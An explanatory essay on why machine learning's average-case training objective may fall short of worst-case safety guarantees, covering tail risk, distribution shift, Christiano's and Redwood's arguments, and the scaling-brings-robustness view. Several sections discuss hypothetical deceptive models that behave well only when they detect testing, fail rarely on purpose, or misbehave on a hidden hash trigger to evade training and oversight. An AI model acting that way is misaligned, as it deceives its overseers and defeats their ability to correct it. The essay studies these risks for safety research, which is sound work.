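# Worst-case safety requirements and the average-case objective of machine learning

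## What training optimizes and what a safety guarantee asks for

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its average error on the examples is small. That is enough for many uses, but it may not be enough where a single error could be catastrophic, because a model with an excellent average can still fail disastrously on a few inputs. Some AI safety researchers have concluded that this kind of training cannot deliver safety. Others reply that models become robust as they become larger and more capable, or that a guarantee is unnecessary if failures are rare enough. Both sides rely on a few statistical quantities that are easy to confuse.

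### Average loss and generalization

A loss function turns each error into a number. Given an input $x$ with right answer $y$, a model $f$ has the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, which is zero for a perfect output and larger for worse ones. For a program that sorts pictures into categories, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong category and 0 for the right one. Language models predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next.

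The expected loss is the average of a model's errors, each weighted by how often its input occurs:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution, meaning the frequency with which each pair of input and answer turns up in the world. Nobody knows $D$, so nobody can compute $R(f)$. Developers instead collect $n$ examples and look for the model with the lowest average loss on that sample, a procedure that statisticians call empirical risk minimization:

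$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

*A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) traces the use of expected loss in the field's standard textbooks and finds it pervasive in both theory and practice. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, also usually optimizes an average, the expected reward.

A low average on the sample is worth something only if it carries over to new inputs. Generalization bounds are theorems about when it does. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives a simple one. Suppose that there are $M$ candidate models, that every loss lies between 0 and a ceiling $C$, and that the $n$ examples are independent draws from $D$. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by more than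 $s$ to $e^{-2ns^2/C^2}$. That does not yet cover the model that training picks, since training picks after seeing the data and may land on the candidate with the luckiest sample. So the proof adds up the probabilities for all $M$ candidates, sets the total equal to a small number $\varepsilon$ and solves for $s$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every candidate then satisfies

$$R(f) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{2n}}$$

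With a million candidates, 100,000 examples, a loss of 0 or 1 and 99% confidence, the last term is just under 0.01, so a classifier that gets 2% of its training pictures wrong will get less than 3% of new ones wrong.

This guarantee is real but narrow. It covers only the average, so the 3% may fall on the inputs where an error does the most harm. It applies only to new inputs from the same distribution as the sample. It also requires a ceiling $C$ on the loss, and a higher ceiling makes the bound looser even for the average. If $C$ must be 400 to include a catastrophe, the margin in the same example grows from 0.0096 to about 3.8.

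The simple theorem's assumptions fail for large language models because successive tokens are not independent, there are far too many candidate models to count, and the loss is unbounded, since a model can give the actual next token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gets around these problems by replacing the count of candidates with the model's compressed size, analyzing each token's loss given the text before it, and capping the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions. The resulting bound tightens as models grow, provided that the training data grow in step, but it is still loose. For typical values, the paper puts the gap at about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information), on top of a training loss of around 2. The guarantee also applies to a modified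 copy of the model, with smoothed predictions and rounded parameters, rather than to the original. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier bounds for large language models, which hold for compressed versions and may not hold for the originals. Even a tight bound of this type would constrain only the average loss over tokens, which one disastrous answer among billions of tokens would barely change.

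### Worst cases, failure probabilities and quantiles

The worst-case loss is the largest loss on any input in a stated set $S$:

$$W_S(f) = \max_{x \in S} \, \ell(f(x), y)$$

The worst-case loss in this formula depends heavily on the choice of $S$, but not on how often each input occurs. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) show a photograph that an image classifier labels a sloth with more than 99% confidence, and a second picture, differing by at most 0.0078 in each pixel, that it labels a race car with more than 99% confidence. If $S$ contains only the original photograph, the worst-case loss is close to zero. If $S$ contains every picture within 0.0078 of it in each pixel, the worst-case loss is about as bad as it can be. If there is no limit on the changes, $S$ includes photographs of real race cars, for which "race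 car" is correct, so it no longer makes sense to test whether the classifier still answers "sloth". A claim that a model is safe in the worst case therefore has no meaning until $S$ is specified. For deliberate attacks, that specification is part of the threat model.

Much research on robustness uses a hybrid. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the adversarial risk as

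$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \, \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes to an input. The maximum sits inside an average. A model can therefore have a low adversarial risk and still fail badly on a handful of rare photographs, with or without any change to them.

Failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution leads to a failure. Which outcomes count as failures must be decided beforehand, and the probability doesn't reflect how severe they are. For language models, chance affects both which input is drawn and which answer the model gives, since the same question can get a different answer each time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one fixed query produces a given behavior, which can be small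 without being zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only the answer produced by choosing the likeliest token at each step, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. A model that samples freely from its own predictions gives every possible text some probability above zero, so for such a model "never" has to mean "with a probability below some threshold", unless a separate mechanism blocks the output.

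Quantile losses are a middle ground between the average loss and the maximum loss. If $F(t)$ is the probability that the loss is at most $t$, the quantile loss at level $p$ is the smallest $t$ for which $F(t) \ge p$. At $p = 0.99$, it is the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) developed ways to bound such quantities from held-out data, on the grounds that a bound on the expected loss is not sufficient where the distribution of errors matters. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* that the common measures are all weighted averages of the same curve of quantile losses. The expected loss weights all levels equally, and a quantile loss puts all the weight on one level. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst stated fraction of cases, weights the highest levels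 equally and ignores the rest. The worst case is the right end of the curve, at $p = 1$.

### Two models, and a choice between them

Take 1,000 equally likely cases and two models. Model A has a loss of 1 on every case. Model B has a loss of 0 on 990 cases, 50 on nine cases and 400 on the remaining one.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Quantile loss at 99% | 1 | 0 |
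| Quantile loss at 99.9% | 1 | 50 |
| Worst-case loss over the 1,000 cases | 1 | 400 |
| Probability of a loss above 10 | 0 | 1% |

Anyone who minimizes the expected loss chooses B, as does anyone who minimizes the 99% quantile, which excludes the one case in 1,000 where B's loss is 400. An engineer who has to rule out a loss of 400 chooses A, even if B is perfect on the other 999 cases.

An average does take disasters into account. B's single worst case contributes 0.40 of its mean loss of 0.85, and if the designer had assigned that case a loss above 550, B's mean would have exceeded 1 and A would have had the lower mean. In principle, then, a designer could keep the average and assign catastrophes the right loss. But that loss has no effect unless the case is in the sample, and 1,000 random draws miss a one-in-a-thousand case 37% of the time. No realistic sample is large enough to reliably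 include a one-in-a-billion case. The loss functions used in practice also don't reflect how harmful an error is. A language model's loss depends on the probability it assigned to the next token, so a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can add less to the loss than an unusual surname.

Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind describe a case much like model B. Their software agents navigated simulated three-dimensional mazes as well as people do, on average. But when the researchers deliberately searched for hard mazes, they found surprisingly simple ones in which the agents completely failed to reach the goal. Random testing almost never turned up such mazes, and the agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls. The study dates from 2018 and was done in simulation, so it doesn't show how often current systems have such gaps. It does show that a system can match human performance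 on average and still be almost certain to fail on some easy inputs, and that an ordinary test set can miss those failures.

### What volume does to a rare failure

Suppose that a model fails on one query in a million and receives a million queries a day. The expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

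In a footnote, Angell and colleagues use these figures and treat the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one as roughly equal, which is accurate only when the expected number is well below one. Over a week the difference hardly matters, since the chance of at least one failure passes 99.9%. When queries have different elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, Jones and colleagues give the chance of at least one failure as $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. Both formulas assume that failures are independent. If thousands of users paste in the same troublesome request on the same afternoon, the long-run number of failures stays the same, but more days pass without any and the bad days have many more.

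A service that handles a million queries a day is now small. By mid-2025, ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users and received about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 2,500 failures a day. To expect only one failure a year, the rate would have to be about one in 900 billion. Whether 2,500 failures a day is tolerable depends on the kind of failure, and one in a million would be an excellent rate for clumsy summaries.

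Testing covers far fewer queries than deployment. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, and that a model can pass such a test and fail in use even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. In the one-in-a-million example, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

### When the distribution moves

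Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model receives in training and those it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less frequent, but the right answer to each stays the same. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when a disease spreads and more patients have it but its symptoms stay the same. In concept shift, the right answer to an input changes, as when a harmless phrase becomes slang for a drug and a content filter that used to classify it correctly is now wrong.

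Covariate shift alone can reverse the choice between the two models, even if neither model changes. Suppose model B's worst case becomes more common and the other 999 cases share the remaining probability equally. B's expected loss exceeds A's once the worst case makes up about 1.4 cases in 1,000, up from one. At one case in ten, B's expected loss is about 40, while A's is still 1.

Something of this sort happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, on December 20, 2025, when a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, with delays that added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update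 Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) states more bluntly that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. The procedure had worked in smaller outages. Each dark signal was no harder to cross than before, but the confirmation process was sized for rare events and could not keep up when the cars encountered thousands of dark signals at once.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that a distribution shift that looks benign across a whole population may hide a large drop in performance for groups whose outcomes the training data systematically left out. A generalization bound of Alquier's simple kind does not apply here, because it assumes that new inputs come from the training distribution. A bound on the worst-case loss does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds when those frequencies change, but only if the new inputs stay inside the stated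 set and the correct answers do not change.

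## The case that preventing catastrophe requires worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), turned these statistical gaps into an argument about safety in a series of essays. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) he defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In 2018 he called the difficulty of optimizing worst-case performance one of the likeliest reasons why alignment might prove impossible for AI built with known machine learning methods. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later built an experiment around the same worry. Together, their writings give this argument:

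1. Some AI systems will make decisions whose worst outcomes are irreversible, and so bad that even one is unacceptable.
2. Training selects a model for its average performance on the cases it meets in training.
3. A model can have an excellent average and still act catastrophically on inputs that were rare or missing in training.
4. Deployment will sooner or later supply such inputs, because it involves far more cases than training did, because conditions change, or because someone goes looking for them.
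5. People can't review every decision before it takes effect, and retraining after a catastrophe comes too late.
6. Good average performance is therefore not enough. Developers also need to ensure that the model never acts catastrophically on any input it could plausibly meet.

A system can perform well on average and still fail disastrously on some inputs, as DeepMind's maze agents did in simulation. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, starts from the same possibility in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. It is harder to settle which systems the argument covers and whether its conclusion follows.

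A worst-case claim has to state which inputs it covers, and the word "plausibly" in the conclusion stands for that set. Christiano specifies the set with an imaginary judge, which he calls an oracle. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. The oracle can examine any transcript, real or invented, and declare it catastrophic. It should do so only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and people have a right to expect it to handle what it observed. The agent can learn from the oracle's verdicts before it acts in the world, but it can't consult the oracle while acting. A single catastrophic transcript in the real world counts as total failure.

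Christiano also assumes that some policy (a rule for choosing actions) avoids catastrophe whatever the world does. A reader's comment under the essay points out that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does, for example by having a pedestrian step out a yard in front of a car. So either the environment must be limited or the oracle must judge decisions as well as outcomes. Christiano's definition leans toward judging decisions. This makes the requirement weaker than it sounds, because it rules out catastrophically bad choices but still allows disasters that no choice could have prevented.

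With unlimited access to the oracle, developers could in principle solve the problem by running the agent in every possible environment before each episode. Whenever they found a catastrophic transcript, they would add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. For a competent learner this process ends, because the number of corrections can't exceed the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of episodes. The difficulty is the size of the search, since an episode with just 100 yes-or-no observations allows about $10^{30}$ different sequences.

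### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano doesn't think every AI system needs a worst-case guarantee. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long period matters. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining the system. After a distribution shift, it may behave badly for a while, but it adapts before much damage accumulates.

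He makes this precise with a bound from online learning, the theory of systems that keep learning while they act. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, $k$ is the number of decisions before the model can learn from new data, and the $O$ allows for a constant factor. Because the total shortfall grows only with the square root of $T$, the shortfall per decision shrinks as the system keeps running. Such a bound is provable for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them on heuristic grounds.

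The bound also shows why the low-stakes approach stops working when a single decision can do great harm. With the constant and the delay both set to 1, a million decisions are enough to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.001 per decision, provided no decision can lose more than 1 unit. If one decision can lose $10^9$ units, it takes $10^{18}$ decisions to guarantee a shortfall of no more than 1 per decision. That would take more than a million years at 2.5 billion decisions a day, the number of messages ChatGPT handled daily in mid-2025. A real system might do far better than the bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* identifies the same difficulty in standard online learning models, whose shortfall is often proportional to the gap between the best and worst achievable utility.

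An AI system can cause harm even when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand what each piece was for. Assuming low stakes removes the need for worst-case guarantees, but the problem of judging whether an action is good remains.

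Redwood Research made the opposite simplification. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) assumed that an overseer can recognize a catastrophe in any example but can't check every output in deployment. They note that people might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterward. They define a high-stakes setting as one with an ordinary measure of average performance and a separate definition of catastrophic failure. The aim is to do the task well without a single catastrophic failure in deployment. Training can miss failures either because deployment brings unfamiliar inputs or because the failures are too rare to appear in training. Redwood deliberately chose a mundane test case, a filter meant to stop a story generator from producing text in which characters are injured.

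### Malign and benign failures

Christiano narrows the requirement further by separating two kinds of failure. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it doesn't know how to handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or end up serving an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended.

He wants worst-case guarantees only against malign failures. Benign failures resemble security holes or human incompetence. They can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they don't systematically push the world away from human values. He thinks eliminating them in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures consistently push the world toward whatever goals such systems tend to pursue, so he considers them an existential risk even without any other dangerous technology. He also thinks they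 are less likely than benign failures and may be possible to rule out.

This makes the argument more plausible, but the guarantee would cover much less. The speeding car in the 2016 example would most likely count as a benign failure under the 2018 distinction, because confusion is a more likely cause than a competent plan to run someone over. A system could therefore meet Christiano's later standard and still cause the catastrophe he had earlier used as his example.

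Christiano concedes that the line is not always clear. A system might predict what a person wants and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is only incompetence, but the search will exploit it, and the system will then optimize capably against the person's real preferences. Christiano hopes to make the line clearer by building systems that accept human correction, which he calls corrigible, instead of systems that try to find the best possible action. In 2018 he called this hope highly speculative.

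Benign failures also matter more in some systems than in others. Many alignment plans use one AI system to train or check another. The research organization FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that an aligned main system that is easy to exploit would not necessarily be dangerous. It worries more about the systems that train or check the main one, because a main system with the wrong goals could exploit their weaknesses. A checker that gets confused by odd inputs fails benignly, but this could let a malign system through. If FAR.AI is right, at least some components need protection against worst-case incompetence too.

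Redwood made a similar distinction in practice. While the story project was under way, Buck Shlegeris wrote in *Redwood Research's current project* that the team didn't count it as a failure when the filter let through an injury that the story generator hadn't understood either. One reason he gave was that the project was aimed at AI systems that do something bad intentionally, not by accident.

### A model that recognizes a test

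Among malign failures, the strongest case against average-based training is a model that behaves well only while it believes people are testing it. In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano divides alignment risk into two main sources. In the first, an AI system is so capable that people can't tell it has done something terrible until it is too late. In the second, the system looks good during training, while people are in control, but turns on them after deployment or once it is too capable for them to correct.

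If a misaligned model could tell training from deployment with certainty, its training loss could exactly match an honest model's. A larger random sample wouldn't help, because every example in it would be a training example. Raising the penalty for catastrophe wouldn't help either, because the model would never incur it during training. Christiano proposes running the model on many simulated inputs that look like real opportunities to seize control. A misaligned model would then reveal itself where it can do no harm, but only if the simulations are convincing.

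A model might also evade training without being able to recognize a test. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan asked how to weigh the story filter's resistance to deliberate attack against its failure rate on ordinary inputs. Ziegler replied that the two measures loosely correspond to two strategies a deceptive model could use. It could wait for some striking change that shows it is in deployment, or it could fail at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it. If it failed on one in a billion inputs, for example, ten million training and test cases would have a 1% chance of exposing it, but at 2.5 billion uses a day it would fail two or three times daily.

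Filan suggested that a model might also steer the world into a situation that training never covered and fail only there. Ziegler replied that steering the world for that purpose already counts as unacceptable behavior, which the overseer should detect and stop. This keeps the definition of failure manageable, but it demands a lot of the overseer, who has to recognize the purpose of actions that may each look harmless.

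Even knowing the trigger for a failure may not be enough to produce an example. Filan quotes a case from the Redwood paper in which a model misbehaves only if a hash of its input (a random-looking string of bits computed by a standard formula) begins with 80 zeros. The paper calls such inputs too rare to find by brute force but common enough to turn up in a large deployment. The second claim is wrong for 80 zeros, because at 2.5 billion inputs a day, one would turn up about once in a trillion years. The example works with 40 zeros. The trigger would then occur about once every 440 days, and a million random tests would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it.

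These are thought experiments about what a model could do, not observations of real models. They show only that if training ever produces such a model, a good average score is no evidence that the model isn't of this kind.

### Whether averaging is the problem

An expected loss accounts for catastrophes if they carry the right cost, as models A and B illustrated, so the inference from "trained on an average" to "unsafe" needs more care than it usually gets. Suppose that a catastrophe costs $10^9$ and has a probability of $10^{-8}$, which adds 10 to the expected loss. A second model, identical except that it avoids the catastrophe at an extra cost of 1 on every case, has an expected loss lower by 9. Minimizing the expected loss therefore selects the safer model without a worst-case objective.

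But a sample of a million random examples has only about a 1% chance of including the catastrophic case. In the other 99% of samples, the catastrophe adds nothing and the safer model looks worse by 1. When the case does appear, it adds 1,000 to the sample average, a hundred times what it should. The estimate would be correct if averaged over many such samples, but almost any single sample gives a badly wrong one. A developer would need about 300 million random examples for a 95% chance of including the case, and someone would have to recognize the catastrophe when it came up.

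Training procedures often add to the problem by capping the influence of extreme cases, which make learning unstable. Shlegeris, for instance, planned to try training the story filter with gradient clipping, a common technique that limits how far any one training step can move a model's parameters. With such a cap, a loss of $10^9$ may have little more effect on the model than a loss of 100. Distribution shift is a separate problem, because the catastrophic case may be far more common in use than it was in training.

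So the fault lies in how developers sample, cap and extrapolate, not in taking an average. Christiano's procedure for hardening an agent supports this reading. It trains the agent with an ordinary learning algorithm, and the reward for a catastrophe is only −1, barely worse than the 0 for an unsuccessful episode. The procedure works because its search keeps adding catastrophic examples until it can find no more. Developers usually don't know where the danger lies, but when they do, they can even keep the expected loss exact. They could make the catastrophic case 1% of the training examples and multiply its loss by one millionth, and it would contribute 10, the correct amount.

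The objection also casts doubt on the word "never". At a probability of $10^{-12}$, the same catastrophe would add only 0.001 to the expected loss, so accepting a loss of 1 on every case to remove it would make the expected loss larger. Insisting on zero probability requires believing either that the loss from a catastrophe has no finite value or that nobody could know the probability to be that low. Christiano's writings are less absolute on this point than his definition of a catastrophe. *Learning with catastrophes* scores a learning algorithm partly by its probability of catastrophic failure, which is not a worst-case measure. In his essay on Redwood, Christiano discloses that he proposed the project and sits on the group's board. He describes the aim as getting as many nines of reliability as possible, closer to 10 to 30 nines than to 99.99%. Ten nines means one failure in ten billion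 uses, which at 2.5 billion uses a day is still one failure every four days. With 30 nines, a failure would effectively never happen.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

People may demand worst-case guarantees for quite different reasons. Shlegeris separates several of these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) and admits that he had been confusing two of them until shortly before he wrote it.

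The reason that best fits a deployed malign model is that the model is optimizing against its overseers. If ten smart people look for hidden traps in an unaligned AI system's plans, the system will probably find a plan whose trap they miss. Even if only a tiny fraction of possible actions would be devastating, the system selects for those actions. Blocking most of its options achieves little if it can use the ones that remain. Human attackers create the same pressure, even when the failure they exploit is benign in Christiano's sense.

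Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, by contrast adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss and does not select for danger. The risk therefore depends less on whether dangerous models could pass training than on how common they are among the models that training might find. Shlegeris reasons that if half of those models were aligned, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is relatively optimistic about that proportion. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that there was no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up by default with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Even if Shah is right, a worst-case standard could still be appropriate for any malign model that did emerge. But the chance of getting one is an ordinary probability and belongs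 in an expected-cost calculation.

Researchers may also assume the worst because it makes their solutions more general. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody does, because a method that survives this assumption also works in easier conditions. Other researchers concentrate on unusually bad scenarios because they think their work would make the most difference there. These are good reasons to study worst-case guarantees, but they are not evidence that safety requires them.

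Another reason on the list does bear on the size of the risk. When many unlikely events could each cause disaster, all of them have to be avoided. Shlegeris's example is a terrorist who infiltrates the team labeling an AI system's training data. He doubts that this will happen, but thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had a probability of 0.1% and they were independent, the chance that at least one would occur would be almost 10%. This argument justifies working on individually improbable failures by adding up their probabilities rather than by assuming the worst. He adds, crediting Ryan Greenblatt, that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

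Expected harm is the right measure for rare failures that no one causes deliberately, provided someone can estimate it. The case for a worst-case standard is strongest where a capable opponent, human or artificial, chooses the inputs or the actions.

### Three routes and Shah's objection

Christiano proposed three kinds of technique for meeting the standard, all of which assume an overseer that can recognize a malign failure. He hopes to provide one through "amplification", which means giving the overseer enough AI assistance to stay smarter than the model being trained.

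- Adversarial training: a second system searches for inputs that lead to catastrophe, and developers train the model on whatever it finds. The search can always miss something. If the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find, the world will discover failures that the search never reached, because the world is far larger than any training procedure.
- Verification: developers look for a certificate that no input makes the system behave badly. Such proofs are extremely hard for any model complex enough to be interesting, and it is unclear what property to prove, since nobody has a formal definition of catastrophe.
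- Transparency: researchers examine the model's internal workings to predict when it would fail, including in situations that they can't reproduce.

Christiano thinks that transparency is more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. A malign failure takes intelligence, and a model becomes intelligent only by doing well on the training data. The machinery behind such a failure must therefore be active in training, where researchers can study it, even though conditions there don't yet make it dangerous. He illustrates this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. Testing the humans' behavior might suggest that they always cooperate, but looking inside their heads might show that they do so only for fear of death and would behave differently if they saw a chance to escape.

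He also warns against training a model until the visible problems disappear, because this may remove the failures researchers can understand and leave the ones they can't. Developers who are at all unsure of their methods should treat a discovered failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

In a written exchange with Christiano, Shah objected that developers who rely on adversarial training have to find every way a system could fail, because a single missed failure could be catastrophic. He thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find them all, but very hard to make a strong argument that it had. He thought transparency adds safety but does not guarantee it. For verification, he considered the lack of a specification nearly fatal on its own. Christiano proposed, among other things, using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification.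 Shah answered that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to a specification, and this one would be slow to consult. He suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio would grow as the environment became more complex.

Christiano replied that this depends on the property. Verification might add little to the resources needed for training if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard enough to use almost all of the model's capacity. A property is easy to satisfy in this sense if a randomly chosen model has it, or if any given model has a close neighbor that does. Avoiding malign failure could be such a property, since a random network doesn't competently pursue any goal. Shah agreed that the resources needed for verification were therefore not a clear obstruction. The specification problem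 remains, though. Nearly every possible model may have a property that nobody knows how to state in a form a verifier could check, and "never competently pursues an unintended goal" seems to be one of these.

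## The case that robustness comes with general capability and scale

Some people respond to Christiano's argument by agreeing that models trained to do well on average fail on rare inputs, but they see those failures as ordinary mistakes that better models will stop making. They think the remedy is scale, meaning more parameters, data and computation, and that most special methods for the worst case are unnecessary.

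### From Sutton's essay to robustness

The view draws on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In each of its examples, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. The chess program that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already beaten methods based on human knowledge of words and vocal tracts.

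Sutton doesn't mention safety or robustness, and all his examples concern how well systems perform a task, so extending the lesson to rare failures takes a further argument. Model B from the earlier example suggests one, since its entire expected loss comes from ten of its 1,000 cases. Once a model has mastered the common cases, training can lower the average loss only by fixing rare ones. More data also supplies more of the rare cases. A one-in-a-thousand case that a small sample can easily miss turns up about 1,000 times in a million draws. And a larger model has the capacity to learn the rule behind such cases, where a smaller one may learn only a shortcut. Rare failures would then disappear as a by-product of ordinary progress, though this can't help against a malign model that behaves perfectly throughout training.

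AI safety researchers have often assumed that robustness would come with capability, according to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. In FAR.AI's sympathetic version of this view, attacks succeed because today's systems are less competent than they look. For example, KataGo plays Go better than any human but struggles with positions that require careful counting, and a truly intelligent system might not have such gaps. FAR.AI found this plausible but was very unsure. In 2023 it gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that this would happen afterward, and a 35% chance that it never would.

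The field's track record is another argument for scale. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that about 10,000 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail) have not solved the problem, while compute and data largely solved other problems that had resisted more than a decade of research. He still thinks it is far from obvious that the first models capable of serious large-scale harm will resist simple jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training).

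Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, arguing that robustness emerges once a model masters a task and that researchers could therefore put less effort into measuring it separately. They tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, presenting each example in 24 ways that should not affect the answer, such as paraphrases or added random characters. They counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were robust on 81% to 94% of examples. If errors fell at random, the expected range would be 33% to 54%.

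That is good evidence that competence and consistency go together. But even on this nearly solved task, between 6% and 19% of the reviews got a different answer in at least one of just 24 harmless versions. The tests included no strong attacks, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to such attacks.

Researchers who explicitly apply Sutton's lesson to safety have reached more mixed conclusions. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that safety problems closely tied to general capability will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on other problems, including resistance to jailbreaks. The post draws on an analysis of dozens of open models that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) published as *Safetywashing*. In that analysis, scores on fixed sets of adversarial examples rise with capability,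 but resistance to attacks tailored to the model is only weakly related to it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* likewise reports that larger language models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

Even OpenAI, which has bet heavily on scale, states a weaker position than "capability brings safety". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "methods that scale" among its principles, meaning safety methods that work better as models become more capable. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), credits computing power for most progress in AI and describes the company's advances in alignment as closely tied to general progress. But he also warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins its list by stating that AI safety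 will not be solved on its own.

### Smooth models need many parameters

The main theoretical argument that scale brings robustness concerns smoothness. A model's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input, anywhere in the input space, so a small constant gives a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and the sign of the output determines its answer. If its Lipschitz constant is 1, an input with output +1 has to move a distance of at least 1 before the answer can flip. If the constant is 100, a distance of just over 0.01 may be enough.

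Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that small models can't have one if they fit noisy data too closely. Take $n$ examples with $d$ numbers in each input, and a model $f$ with $p$ parameters. Part of the variation in the answers is noise that the inputs can't explain, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the model's average squared error on the training examples is below $\sigma^2$ by at least $\epsilon$, then with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

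$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

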